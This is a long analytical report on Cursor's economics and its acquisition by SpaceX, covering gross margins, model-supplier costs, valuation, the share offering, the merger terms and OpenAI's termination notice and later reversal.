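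Reuters reported $2.6 billion in annualized revenue from business customers. That would be 87% of a $3 billion total, far above the other estimates, but 65% of the $4 billion reported for June, which is close to them. The $2.6 billion is therefore most likely part of the $4 billion total. Reuters may also have counted small teams that Sacra's "large corporate buyers" leaves out, in which case business customers could have supplied well over 60% of a smaller total.

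The share matters because, Sacra reported, Cursor's large business accounts had a positive gross margin in April while individual accounts still ran at a loss. Gross margin is the revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, which for Cursor are mostly payments for models and computing. Salaries and the cost of training new models come out of what remains.

### How a $20 subscription could lose money

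Individuals could subscribe to Cursor for $20 a month, or $200 for a plan with much more usage. The model's supplier charged Cursor for every token the model processed or generated, regardless of what the subscriber paid.

Take the gift-card fix from earlier, in which the model receives the whole history of the session again at every step. Suppose the job takes ten steps, in which the model reads 300,000 tokens in total and writes 10,000. At a price of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, the job costs Cursor

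0.3 × $3 + 0.01 × $15 = $0.90 + $0.15 = $1.05.

A subscriber who gives the agent ten such jobs a month costs Cursor $10.50, leaving $9.50 of the $20 subscription. One who gives it ten every working day, or about 200 a month, costs $210, so Cursor loses $190. If nine of every ten subscribers are light users and one is heavy, Cursor makes a profit on the nine but loses money overall. Ten subscriptions bring in $200 and cost $304.50, for a gross margin of −52%.

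The prices and the mix of users are assumptions, and suppliers charge less for text the model has recently processed. But Newcomer described the same pattern in 2025. Sources familiar with the figures said Cursor had negative gross margins and that the largest losses came from some individual developers whose heavy use ran up bills with Anthropic. Business contracts did better because they combined a fee per user with charges for usage.

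Cursor tried to fix this by changing its prices. Its $20 plan had included 500 requests a month, and a request counted once whether it changed one line or had an agent work on the whole codebase. Cursor could tolerate this when most requests were short. By July 2025, it had replaced the 500 requests with an allowance based on the cost of the models used. Some subscribers used up the allowance quickly and received unexpected charges. Cursor apologised for explaining the change badly and refunded them.

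Contrary Research's *Cursor's $60 Billion Escape Hatch* reported a gross margin of −23% for January 2026, half a year after the new pricing, so Cursor was spending $123 to serve every $100 of sales. With a strict meter, the heavy user in the example would use up the $20 allowance after 19 jobs and pay for the other 181, and Cursor should at least break even on model costs. It must therefore still have been giving away a good deal of usage through generous allowances, discounts or free accounts.

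Other sellers of coding agents also lost money on heavy users. In April Microsoft's GitHub stopped accepting new subscribers to its paid Copilot plans. A vice-president said that a handful of requests now often cost GitHub more than the price of a plan. Poor management alone therefore does not explain Cursor's losses, though Microsoft could afford such losses for much longer.

### What Composer did for the margin

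By April, Cursor had a slightly positive gross margin, which The Next Web credited to Composer and to cheaper outside models. Asplund still put the margin at about −20% in June. That may be the January estimate of −23% carried forward, since the two figures are so close and the model changes explain how the margin could have risen by April.

Breaking even required costs to fall from $123 to $100 per $100 of revenue, a cut of 19%. Suppose a job costs a quarter as much on Composer as on a rival's model. Moving a share x of the work to Composer then reduces total cost by 0.75x, so Cursor would need

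0.75x = 0.19, or x ≈ 25%.

Cursor could plausibly have moved a quarter of the work in three months, since it released Composer 2 in March and controlled which model its editor offered by default. A larger share of business customers would also have helped.

Cursor's gross margin makes Composer look cheaper than it was, because payments to Anthropic lower the margin but the cost of renting GPUs to train Composer normally counts as research and is left out. Contrary Research reported a loss of nearly $900 million for Cursor's last fiscal year. If that year roughly matched 2025, sales were a little over $500 million, and even a gross margin of −23% for the whole year would explain only about $120 million of the loss. Most of the loss must then have come from other costs, such as training, salaries and shares given to staff.

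Some of the loss was probably not cash, since Cursor raised $3.2 billion in two funding rounds in June and November 2025 and still had $2.7 billion at the end of the fiscal year. *SpaceX’s IPO filing is full of surprises* (Garfinkle, 2026) put Cursor's total assets at $3.1 billion and its liabilities at about $550 million. Cursor was in no danger of running out of money that spring, but it lacked the much larger sums it would need to train models as good as its suppliers'.

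### Buying from Anthropic and OpenAI while competing with them

When SpaceX agreed to the purchase, it hoped to use Cursor to challenge Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Microsoft's GitHub Copilot and Google's Jules, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also supplied Cursor with models.

Anthropic had entered the market in February 2025, when Cursor was already well known. Asplund dated the revenue of the main products as follows.

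| Product | Annualized revenue | Date |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | $400 million | November 2024 |
| Cursor | $1.2 billion | End of 2025 |
| Codex | $1 billion | January 2026 |
| Claude Code | $2.5 billion | February 2026 |

Cursor was at $2 billion in February 2026, so Claude Code had overtaken it within a year of release, even though Cursor was growing faster than almost any software company before it. According to Asplund, Cursor responded by declaring a state of emergency and prioritizing the training of its own model.

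As the supplier, Anthropic has a price advantage over Cursor that better software cannot remove. Suppose the $1.05 job costs Anthropic 50 cents to run. If both companies sell a $200 plan, Anthropic can include 400 jobs before it loses money on running costs. Cursor, which pays list price for the same model, loses money after 190. To match Anthropic's 400 jobs, Cursor would have to pay Anthropic $420 for a plan that brings in $200.

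Futurum's *Why SpaceX-Cursor Works for Both* reported that Cursor paid open-market rates for these models. It also repeated a venture investor's remark to Fortune that Anthropic was trying to drown out Cursor on price. One investor's opinion is thin evidence of intent, and Anthropic had an ordinary reason to sell generous plans, which was to win programmers from OpenAI. The plans affected Cursor in much the same way whatever their purpose. Computing capacity limited how generous Anthropic could be. In April, while short of capacity, it tested withholding Claude Code from about 2% of new individual subscribers.

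Cursor did have some leverage over its suppliers because it bought so many tokens. A supplier that refused to sell to it would have lost that revenue and perhaps sent Cursor's users to another supplier's model. In *SpaceX x Cursor*, PitchBook's note on the deal, Granda (2026) considered the free choice of models to be Cursor's strongest defence against competitors.

That defence depended on suppliers continuing to sell to Cursor, and it did not improve the margin when customers chose the most expensive model. Some customers were leaving anyway. Futurum noted that Valon publicly gave up Cursor in February, which prompted a wave of sceptical commentary. The Information's *Behind Cursor’s Deal With SpaceX, Anthropic and Compute Costs Loomed Large* identified reliance on a supplier that was also a competitor, and the cost of replacing that supplier, as the two pressures that an agreement with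 SpaceX could relieve.

### The $2 billion round that Cursor abandoned

Cursor could also pay for its models by raising money from investors. On 17 April, two days before Cursor signed with SpaceX, Bloomberg's *Cursor In Talks to Raise $2 Billion at Over $50 Billion Value* (2026) reported that the company was in advanced talks with investors. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture firm and existing shareholder, would co-lead the round, and Nvidia planned to take part. TechCrunch's *Sources* reported that Thrive Capital would be the other lead investor and that investors had already offered more than Cursor was seeking.

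Contrary Research gave a less flattering account, in which several investors that specialise in large, late rounds, including Iconiq, had shown little interest. Many had just invested in OpenAI and Anthropic and were not ready to back a competitor at $50 billion. Both accounts can be true. Cursor found buyers for $2 billion of shares, mostly among its existing investors, but it might not have been able to raise the much larger sums that model training would require.

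At a valuation of $50 billion before the new money, the $2 billion would have bought 3.8% of the company (2 ÷ 52). The price therefore reflected what a few investors would pay for a small stake, normally in preferred stock. If the company sold for a low price, holders of that stock would get their money back before common shareholders got anything. A buyer of the whole company has no such protection, so the funding round's valuation is not good evidence that all of Cursor was worth $50 billion.

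Cursor cancelled the round after making the agreement with SpaceX. SpaceX's $60 billion price was 20% more than the valuation in that round and slightly more than twice the $29.3 billion valuation of November 2025. In March, Garfinkle (2026) had reported in *The rise and uncertain future of $29 billion AI coding startup Cursor* that investors were divided about where the company was heading. Some expected it to list its shares, which would have required much better unit economics (the profit or loss on each customer). Others thought a very large acquisition by OpenAI was possible, as Nusca recalled when the option became public.

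### Twenty times revenue

Investors often compare fast-growing companies that have no profits by dividing each company's value by its annualized revenue. Cursor's annualized revenue had reached $3 billion by May, so the $60 billion price was 20 times revenue. Because the price was fixed, that multiple fell each month as revenue grew.

| Date | Basis of the valuation | Valuation | Annualized revenue | Multiple |
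|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Funding round | $9.9 billion | $500 million | 20 |
| November 2025 | Funding round | $29.3 billion | $1 billion | 29 |
| April 2026 | Abandoned round | $50 billion | $2.7 billion | 19 |
| April 2026 | SpaceX's option | $60 billion | $2.7 billion | 22 |
| May 2026 | SpaceX's option | $60 billion | $3 billion | 20 |
| June 2026 | Merger agreement | $60 billion | About $4 billion | 15 |

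Granda calculated a multiple of 30 in April and called it "rich but not irrational", but he used the $2 billion figure from February. By late April, Contrary Research put the figure at $2.7 billion. The price looks much steeper against actual sales, at about 46 times the $1.3 billion that Cursor took in over the eleven months to May.

A multiple of 20 can be cheap or absurd, depending on growth and on how much of the revenue eventually becomes profit. Suppose a buyer wants a return of 15% a year for five years, and that investors will then value Cursor at 25 times its yearly profit. The $60 billion has to grow to

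60 × 1.15⁵ ≈ $121 billion,

which requires a yearly profit of 121 ÷ 25 ≈ $4.8 billion. How much Cursor must sell to earn that depends on its profit margin after all costs and tax.

| Profit margin in year five | Revenue needed | Growth needed each year from $3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $48 billion | 74% |
| 20% | $24 billion | 52% |
| 30% | $16 billion | 40% |

The growth was plausible for a company whose revenue had grown sixfold in the eleven months to May. Reaching $24 billion by the same date would take growth of about 36% a year if Cursor first met its forecast, reported by Sacra, of more than $6 billion by the end of 2026.

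The margin was the harder part. To keep 20% of revenue after tax, Cursor would have to earn about 25% before tax. If research, sales and administration took another 35%, its gross margin would have to be 60%, compared with roughly zero in April. It would then spend $40 to serve every $100 of sales, down from $123 in January. If Composer cost a quarter as much as a rival's model, and prices and usage stayed the same, Cursor would have to move 90% of its work from the models it bought to Composer.

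### The case that the price was too high

A multiple of revenue doesn't account for margins, and most of Cursor's revenue went to other companies. An ordinary software company may keep 70 or 80 cents of each dollar after the cost of serving customers. Even if Cursor's "slight" positive margin was 5%, it kept $150 million a year from $3 billion of sales, and SpaceX's $60 billion price was 400 times that. Growth is worth very little at such a margin, since a company can sell almost any amount of a product by charging less than it costs to provide.

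Cursor's rivals could also keep its margin down. Anthropic and OpenAI set the prices of the models Cursor relied on most and of the products it mainly competed with, and they had more money and better models. The investors who declined the funding round had evaluated Cursor as an independent company and did not want it at $50 billion, a sixth less than SpaceX agreed to pay.

Granda further objected that SpaceX in particular might damage Cursor by buying it. Cursor was valuable because its users could choose any model, and SpaceX, with its own model to promote, would have reason to push them towards Grok. Granda also doubted that more spending on AI was the best use of SpaceX's money, when its rockets and satellites had a clearer path to profit.

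### The case that it was fair

The price was in line with what other investors had recently paid. The November round valued Cursor at 29 times revenue. SpaceX paid 20 times revenue or less, after Cursor's sales had at least tripled. The price was 20% above that of the abandoned round, a modest premium given that buyers of whole companies usually pay more than the price of a minority stake. SpaceX would also have owed fees for walking away, so buying was worthwhile if Cursor was worth more than $50 billion.

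SpaceX could also use its own GPUs and models to replace Cursor's payments to Anthropic with the cost of running Grok or Composer, which an independent Cursor could not do. Asplund compared the purchase to SpaceX's practice of making its own rocket engines instead of buying them. In the example, the heavy user's 200 jobs would cost $50 a month on a model at a quarter of the price, so a $200 plan would make $150 instead of losing $10. Cursor's records of programmers at work could make Grok better at coding, a benefit that would not appear in Cursor's accounts.

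This argument is stronger than the comparison with earlier rounds, since those rounds may have been too expensive. But serving Cursor users on its own chips cost SpaceX the rent it could have charged Anthropic or Google for them, so it saved only the supplier's profit margin and whatever it gained from using a smaller or more efficient model.

For a purely financial investor, $60 billion was a high price in the spring of 2026, because it depended on a gross margin far above any Cursor had achieved. For SpaceX, the price was defensible if programmers would accept its models for most of their work. By the time SpaceX signed in June, it had some reason to expect this, because Composer 2.5 was already scoring close to the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It had much less evidence when it agreed the price in April.

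## The share offering, payment in stock and the completed purchase

SpaceX fixed the price of Cursor in April but did not commit to the purchase until June. According to press reports, it waited because buying Cursor before its planned share listing would have added to what it had to disclose to investors, and because it wanted to pay with listed shares. Clauses in the merger agreement are relevant to both reasons but support the second more strongly.

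### Why SpaceX did not buy at once

Rule 3-05, a US securities regulation, can require a company to publish the audited accounts of a business it has bought or will probably buy, but only if the purchase is large relative to the buyer. One of the rule's tests compares the purchase price with the market value of the buyer's shares, or with the buyer's total assets if it has no market value. At the price SpaceX expected for its share offering, $60 billion was about 3.4% of its market value, far below the lowest threshold of 20%. If SpaceX had been unlisted, it would have needed more than $300 billion of assets to stay under that threshold, and it had far less.

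The merger agreement that SpaceX filed in June shows that the companies had planned for this rule. Cursor had to deliver two years of audited accounts by 30 April, eleven days after it signed the option, and quarterly accounts by 15 May. SpaceX published its prospectus on 20 May. SpaceX could cancel the merger over a missed deadline, but only if it was still unlisted.

SpaceX therefore still had to collect Cursor's accounts despite the option, and it published some of the figures in its prospectus. Completing a purchase before the listing would have required more work, such as valuing Cursor's software and customer contracts, but a purchase was unlikely to close that soon. The eventual merger took 59 days from signing to completion. At that pace, a merger agreement signed on 19 April would have closed on 17 June, five days after the listing.

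Payment in shares is the better explanation. SpaceX could value its shares at the market price only if it had completed its offering by the day it signed the merger agreement. Otherwise, its latest tax appraisal would apply, even if the shares had a market price long before the merger closed. The offering closed on 15 June, and SpaceX signed on 16 June.

If the appraisal had matched the $1.25 trillion valuation from the February merger with xAI, each SpaceX share would have been valued at roughly $100. SpaceX would then have needed about 600 million shares to pay $60 billion, compared with 444 million at the offering price of $135.

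Cursor's owners had their own reason to prefer listed shares, which they could eventually sell on an exchange, while SpaceX's bylaws restricted transfers of its unlisted shares. Shares of either kind also had a tax advantage over cash, because the companies structured the merger as a "reorganization" under American tax law. Shareholders in a reorganization generally owe no tax on their gains until they sell the new shares.

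The option also let SpaceX abandon the purchase if the listing went badly, although it would have owed Cursor a large fee.

### What Cursor added to the case for investors

SpaceX needed to persuade investors that its AI business would one day justify the cost. The business had lost twice as much as it took in during 2025, and its spending kept growing. *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value* (Nordqvist, 2026) reported that in the second quarter of 2026, when the listing took place, the AI business had revenue of $2.56 billion, an operating loss of $1.26 billion and capital expenditure of $15.83 billion. This spending on lasting assets such as data centres was about six times the AI business's revenue and 86% of the whole company's capital expenditure.

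Most of that revenue came from AI services and computing infrastructure, including the lease to Anthropic, rather than from advertising on X. Investors could see that other companies wanted SpaceX's chips, but they had much less evidence that businesses wanted its AI software.

The prospectus nevertheless based most of its case on such software. SpaceX estimated that its total addressable market, the yearly sales it would make if it won every possible customer, was $28.5 trillion, excluding China and Russia.

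| Part of the estimate | Size |
|---|---|
| Enterprise applications of AI | $22.7 trillion |
| AI infrastructure | $2.4 trillion |
| Satellite and mobile connectivity | $1.6 trillion |
| Consumer AI subscriptions | $760 billion |
| Digital advertising | $600 billion |
| Space | $370 billion |

Enterprise applications made up 80% of the total, and rockets and other space services about 1%. The $22.7 trillion is roughly a fifth of the world's yearly economic output, so it makes sense only if AI does much of the work that companies now pay people to do. SpaceX warned in the same document that its market estimates might prove inaccurate, and an addressable market is not a sales forecast. Cursor's annualized revenue of $3 billion in May was 0.013% of that market.

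Cursor gave SpaceX something to show investors in a category where it had sold very little. In its prospectus, SpaceX called the partnership "a compelling extension of our strategy" to own the chips, the models and the applications that run on them. It argued that programmers use coding tools often enough to create steady demand for computing, and that Cursor could bring SpaceX's models to them. The option let SpaceX present this plan to investors before committing to buy Cursor.

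### The share offering

SpaceX offered 555,555,555 Class A shares at $135 each, for a total of $75 billion. The banks managing the sale had 30 days to buy another 83,333,333 shares at the same price, and they bought all of them. SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) put the proceeds at about $85.7 billion. At $135 each, the 638,888,888 shares come to $86.25 billion, and the banks' commission may account for the difference.

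SpaceX also offered shares to small investors in Europe. Its *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026) covered up to 55,555,555 shares at no more than $162 each.

Trading began on 12 June. MarketBeat's *SpaceX (SPCX) 10K Form and Latest SEC Filings 2026* (2026) recorded an early closing price of $160.95, 19% above the offering price. According to the broker XTB, SpaceX ended June with $100 billion in cash and investments, having also borrowed $25 billion by selling bonds. That was enough to buy Cursor outright, but SpaceX had invested $18.4 billion in the second quarter alone. Spending $60 billion on Cursor would have left $40 billion, enough for about two more quarters of investment at that rate, not counting any cash the business brought in.

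### How the merger worked

SpaceX exercised the option before it signed the merger agreement on 16 June. *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official* (Dina, 2026) reported that the merger was due to close in the third quarter. SpaceX's own shareholders had no vote on the merger, because the new shares would add only a few per cent to the total.

On completion, SpaceX's subsidiary X67 Inc. would merge into Cursor and cease to exist. Its shares would become 1,000 shares of Cursor, all owned by SpaceX, and its directors would become Cursor's directors. Lawyers often use this structure because the purchased company remains the same legal entity, so most of its contracts continue without new signatures. Customers and suppliers can still leave if their contracts allow it after a change of owner.

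At the same moment, Cursor's common and preferred shares would both convert into SpaceX shares at the same rate. Shareholders who had not approved the merger could instead ask a Delaware court to set a fair cash value for their stock.

The agreement also gave important staff a reason to stay. Some employees who already owned Cursor shares signed "revest agreements", which typically make people earn back part of their shares by remaining in their jobs.

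### The seven-day price

The number of SpaceX shares depended on their volume-weighted average closing price over the seven trading days before completion. Suppose the shares close at $120 on a day when investors trade 100 million of them, and at $130 on a day when they trade 300 million. The simple average is $125, but the weighted average is

(120 × 100 + 130 × 300) ÷ 400 = $127.50.

Days with heavier trading count for more, and no single day decides the result. SpaceX also could not wait long for a better week, because it had to complete the merger within four business days of meeting the last condition.

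For a purchase completed on 14 August, the seven days ran from 5 to 13 August. SpaceX had published its first quarterly results as a listed company on 4 August. *SpaceX postQ* (Patra and Kapadia, 2026) reported that revenue had risen 91.9% in a year to $7.8 billion, beating analysts' forecasts by 14.6%. The shares still fell to about $116 in trading that evening, XTB reported, and they had been roughly 10% lower in late July. A lower share price meant that SpaceX would issue more new shares, diluting its existing shareholders.

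| Share price | When | Shares needed for $60 billion | Addition to SpaceX's 13.18 billion shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than $232 | Peak after the listing | Fewer than 259 million | Less than 2.0% |
| $161 | Early trading | 373 million | 2.8% |
| $135 | Share offering | 444 million | 3.4% |
| $116 | Evening of 4 August | 517 million | 3.9% |
| About $105 | Low in late July | About 570 million | 4.3% |

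### What Cursor's owners and staff received

In its filing on completion, SpaceX gave the number of shares for Cursor's common and preferred stock as 389,289,254. Cursor's shareholders did not receive the whole $60 billion, because part of it went to staff awards. Dividing $60 billion by that number of shares therefore gives a misleading price of about $154 a share, well above what the shares had traded for on 4 August.

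The merger agreement first divided $60 billion by all of Cursor's shares, including those it might later have to issue to staff. Some staff held restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that an employee earns over time, or "vests". Others held options to buy shares at a fixed price. Both counted in full. Nordqvist's account of the filing and TMTPost's *SpaceX完成收购Cursor* give the number of SpaceX shares behind each group, which makes it possible to work out the real price:

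$60 billion ÷ 464.54 million ≈ $129.

| Holders | SpaceX shares | Value at $129.16 |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of common and preferred stock | 389.29 million | $50.3 billion |
| Staff with vested stock units | 1.75 million | $0.2 billion |
| Staff with unvested stock units | 29.13 million | $3.8 billion |
| Staff with options | 44.37 million | $5.7 billion |
| Total | 464.54 million | $60.0 billion |

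SpaceX paid with shares valued slightly below the $135 offering price, so it needed about 20 million more shares than it would have at $135.

The options were worth less to staff than the table suggests. Cursor had about 47.1 million shares in April, counting all staff awards, so each share was worth about $1,275 at the agreed price, or 9.87 SpaceX shares at $129.16 each. An engineer's option to buy one Cursor share for $100, for example, would become an option to buy 9.87 SpaceX shares at about $10.13 each. The engineer would still have to pay $100 to use it and would gain $1,175, but the formula counted the option as $1,275. If every option had a $100 exercise price, Cursor's owners and staff would have received about $0.5 billion less than the headline figure.

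Based on the prospectus, the purchase would have required 444 million shares at the $135 offering price, or 3.4% of the 13.08 billion that SpaceX expected to have outstanding. On completion, SpaceX owed 391 million new shares for Cursor's stock and vested units, which added about 3% to the 13.18 billion outstanding by late July. An investor who had owned 1% of SpaceX would then own 0.971%, or 0.966% if staff eventually receive all the shares behind their other awards.

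Cursor's owners could not all sell their shares immediately, because SpaceX issued them privately, without registering them for public sale, and the agreement provided for a lock-up, a period in which holders may not sell. The $129 was therefore a value on paper, and the amount an owner received from selling depended on the share price after the lock-up ended.

### Competition review and completion

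The merger needed antitrust clearance in the United States and approval in certain other countries, which the companies listed in a confidential schedule. They had 20 business days from signing to notify the American authorities. A standard review then lasts 30 days, but the authorities can open a full investigation, which usually takes many months.

Regulators had some grounds to look more closely at the merger. It would combine Cursor with a competing agent, Grok Build. It would also give SpaceX more to gain from hindering Anthropic, whose lease SpaceX could end at short notice. But Grok Build was a month old when the companies signed, and the merger could strengthen a weaker rival to Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. SpaceX would also lose Anthropic's rent if it ended the lease and found no other tenant.

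The trade publication SatNews (2026) reported on 13 August that the federal review was nearly finished and mentioned no objections. The merger took effect the next day. There was time for a standard review but hardly for a full investigation, so the American authorities probably cleared the purchase without one. Advisor Perspectives called the purchase one of the largest technology acquisitions ever.

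SpaceX expected to record most of the price as goodwill, which is the amount a buyer pays above the value of the assets it can identify. If SpaceX later concludes that Cursor is worth less than the purchase price, it will have to write down the goodwill and report a loss, even though it paid no cash.

### Did SpaceX pay with overvalued shares?

One criticism of the deal is that SpaceX could afford Cursor only because investors were paying too much for SpaceX. At $129 a share, SpaceX was worth about $1.7 trillion, or 55 times its annualized second-quarter revenue, compared with 15 to 20 times for Cursor. SpaceX was therefore paying with shares that were more expensive, relative to revenue, than the company it was buying. If Cursor's annualized revenue had reached $4 billion, it would contribute about 11% of the two companies' combined total, while its owners and staff would get 3.4% of the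 shares.

Many traders were betting that SpaceX's share price would fall. XTB cited data showing that short sellers, who borrow shares and sell them hoping to buy them back for less, had sold the equivalent of 34% of the publicly tradable shares. The offering had put only about 5% of SpaceX's shares on the market. When so few shares are for sale, a fairly small group of enthusiastic buyers can set the price for the whole company.

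A dollar of SpaceX's revenue could reasonably be worth more than a dollar of Cursor's, which weakens the comparison of revenues. SpaceX had a satellite internet business and dominated rocket launches, while Cursor had only just stopped losing money on serving its customers. Short selling shows that opinion was divided, but someone was willing to buy every share the short sellers sold.

Later prices also support SpaceX's defenders. In October the shares traded at $156.76, about 21% more than the price used for the merger, and the analysts' targets listed by Google averaged $216. At the October price, the 464.5 million shares would have been worth $72.8 billion. On that evidence, SpaceX had paid with undervalued shares. The targets deserve some caution, since several came from banks that had helped sell the shares in June, including Morgan Stanley, Citi and Barclays. They also ranged from $75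 to $450, so their average is a poor guide to what a share is worth.

### Who would gain and who would lose

If SpaceX's shares were overvalued, its existing shareholders gained at the expense of Cursor's owners. The gain is smaller, or becomes a loss, if Cursor was overvalued too.

The table shows the result for SpaceX's existing shareholders as a group if Cursor's owners and staff end up with 3.4% of the combined company. It excludes what staff pay to exercise their options.

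| Real value of SpaceX's shares, compared with the market price | If Cursor is worth $60 billion | If Cursor is worth $30 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Gain of $23 billion | Loss of $6 billion |
| 80% | Gain of $12 billion | Loss of $17 billion |
| 100% | No gain or loss | Loss of $29 billion |
| 120% | Loss of $12 billion | Loss of $41 billion |

In the second row, SpaceX is really worth 80% of its market price, or about $1,362 billion. Adding a Cursor worth $60 billion brings the total to $1,422 billion. Cursor's former owners and staff hold 3.4% of that, or about $48 billion. They gave up $60 billion, so they lose about $12 billion, which SpaceX's earlier shareholders gain.

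Paying with overvalued shares reduces the loss on a bad purchase but does not necessarily eliminate it. If Cursor was worth only half its price, SpaceX's shareholders lost money even if the shares used to pay for it were worth only 60% of their market price. They would have done better if SpaceX had sold new shares at the high price and kept the cash.

If SpaceX's shares were overvalued, investors who bought them in the June offering paid too much. The Cursor purchase recovered a little of their loss by shifting some of it to Cursor's owners, who received those shares as payment. Cursor's owners could pass the loss on by selling before the price fell, but the lock-up limited such sales. Staff with unvested awards had the least protection, because they had to keep working for shares whose price might drop before they received them.

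Musk had more at stake than anyone else because he held about 46% of SpaceX's shares, including some he would keep only if the company met certain targets. He therefore bore nearly half of any loss from overpaying. The purchase reduced his share of the votes only slightly, from about 82.3% to 81.8%, because most of his shares carried ten votes each and the new shares carried one.

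## Cursor under SpaceX ownership

When SpaceX took over on 14 August, Cursor's customers could choose among models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as well as Grok and Composer. Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models, because it did not trust the new owner. OpenAI reversed that decision on 2 December, two days after Cursor became Grok Build.

### Why customers wanted a choice of models

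The leading coding model changed often. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in mid-April 2026, and within two weeks OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored higher on Terminal-Bench. Both companies had stronger models by the autumn. Cursor users could switch models from a menu, while Claude Code users who wanted to switch had to learn a different product.

A company with hundreds of programmers saved more because it could approve one editor, sign one contract and still switch models. It could also use a cheap model for the gift-card fix and an expensive one for redesigning the shop's payment system.

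SpaceX's ownership created a risk that Cursor would steer customers towards Grok through default settings and prices, as Granda had warned in April. It also gave Cursor's outside suppliers a reason to leave. Cursor had not been strictly neutral since October 2025, when it began to promote Composer, but while independent it needed those suppliers and had no parent company with a rival model to sell.

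### OpenAI's notice and its reversal

On 28 August, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end its contract with Cursor and proposed 12 November as the last day, which was the longest notice the contract allowed. Cursor would keep access to existing models until then but would receive no new ones, including Astra, which OpenAI was preparing to release.

Most of Cursor's contracts continued after the merger, but its contract with OpenAI gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of control. OpenAI may have acted so soon because it would permanently lose the right to cancel when that time ran out. It could still withdraw a cancellation notice later if the two companies agreed on new terms.

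OpenAI based its distrust on past dealings with Musk's companies. It wrote that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter. *cursor openai termination ends ide support november 12* (Hart, 2026) described this contract as a data licensing deal. OpenAI also cited Musk's admission in court that xAI had used OpenAI's models to train Grok, which broke OpenAI's terms of service. It added that more capable models gave it more responsibility to make sure customers followed those terms. OpenAI usually relies on custom contracts to hold large partners to its terms, but such a contract is of little use with a partner it expects to break them.

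The admission in court showed that distillation was a real risk. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to leave, since Cursor competed with Codex. OpenAI's plan would not have kept its models' answers out of Cursor's software, because developers could still have used the models there with their own API keys, which bill usage to the customer's account. OpenAI could, however, have shut down individual accounts that broke its rules.

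Using a personal key would also have cost developers more. tbreak, a technology site, listed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at $5 per million tokens read and $30 per million written. At those prices, a job like the gift-card fix, which reads 300,000 tokens and writes 10,000, costs

0.3 × $5 + 0.01 × $30 = $1.80.

Ten such jobs a month would have added $18 to a $20 subscription. Some functions would have stopped working, because several of Cursor's most convenient features relied on the company's own access to the models (Popular AI, 2026, *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off*).

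Truell played down the loss. He said OpenAI's models accounted for only 5% of Cursor's AI traffic, Hart reported. According to Crowdfund Insider's *OpenAI Terminates Cursor Collab Following SpaceX Acquisition*, he also said that talks with OpenAI were under way and that Cursor had long regarded it as a neutral supplier. He had an obvious reason to choose a reassuring number, and traffic is a poor measure of how much customers value the models. A developer who uses OpenAI's models only for the hardest problems may generate little traffic but still cancel if those models disappear.

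On 12 November OpenAI extended Cursor's access without announcing an end date. Three weeks later the companies signed a new agreement that kept OpenAI's models in the product and added Astra, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, reported that the deal covered the whole GPT-6 family and strengthened protections on the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs. Those protections presumably address distillation. OpenAI credited "important technical progress" by the two companies' teams.

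Developers therefore never lost an OpenAI model they already had in Cursor, but they had to wait for Astra. The notice also seems to have helped OpenAI, which kept a customer it had nearly given up and got better terms than before. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI had failed in May, and the companies reached this agreement after a year of fighting in court.

### Why Anthropic and Google kept supplying Cursor

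Anthropic took the opposite approach. Hours after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said the company planned to devote more computing capacity to Claude in Cursor, according to a report carried by Euronext. Anthropic had cut off xAI's developers in January, but it evidently saw Cursor's paying customers differently.

Anthropic stood to gain sales from OpenAI's departure. It also depended on GPUs leased from SpaceX, which could end the lease at short notice, so a dispute over Cursor could have threatened the computing capacity it needed for Claude. SpaceX had as much reason to avoid a dispute, because it could have lost Anthropic's lease payments.

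Google's models also stayed available in Cursor. Like Anthropic, Google had its own coding agent and leased GPUs from SpaceX. The leases probably made both companies more willing to cooperate, but they cannot be the whole explanation, since both had sold models to Cursor before leasing the GPUs.

### The combined team and an agent for office work

Truell became senior vice-president of AI software at SpaceXSI, and Cursor's team moved into that unit, according to Ehsan (2026) in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*. Anysphere continued to exist as a SpaceX subsidiary.

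Customers saw little change at first. According to The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*, Cursor had kept its name and blog and was still buying companies. Cursor had announced its purchase of the startup Firetiger the day before the merger took effect. It told customers that SpaceX's GPUs would let it build stronger models that cost less to run.

The companies were already working on products for people who do not program. The Information reported in the summer that Cursor was developing a general-purpose agent to compete with Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Two people familiar with the project said it began after Cursor started leasing computing capacity from SpaceX in April.

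An office agent works in a loop similar to the one for the gift-card fix. Asked to check a month's expenses, it might search a folder for receipts, copy the amounts into a spreadsheet and draft an email about any missing receipts. The harness can run tests on the shop's code, but an expense report rarely comes with a test, so the agent gets less warning of its mistakes.

Grok Bot, released on 11 August, may have come from that project. The Next Web described it as a joint product of SpaceX and Cursor that works like a team of agents, taking on assignments through the day. Office work mattered more to SpaceX than coding alone because the company had told investors that business uses of AI were by far its largest potential market.

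AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026) lists a September release of Cursor's coding product for long-running coding tasks and an October one that let agents operate other applications. After the gift-card fix, for example, an agent could open the shop's checkout page to see whether the delivery charge was gone. Also in October, SpaceX began selling Grok, Cursor and X Premium, the paid version of X, in a single subscription.

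### Cursor becomes Grok Build

On 30 November SpaceXSI renamed the Cursor application after its own terminal tool and announced on X that it had rewritten the product "from scratch". The company claimed that the new version was 3 to 10 times faster and used less memory.

In a narrower, more detailed description, SpaceXSI said the "core app experience" was unchanged, including the code editor and the choice of outside models, Ehsan reported. The rewritten part was the Agents Window, where developers start agents, follow their work and switch between them. SpaceXSI claimed the window was three times more responsive, and was still offering it as an open test version.

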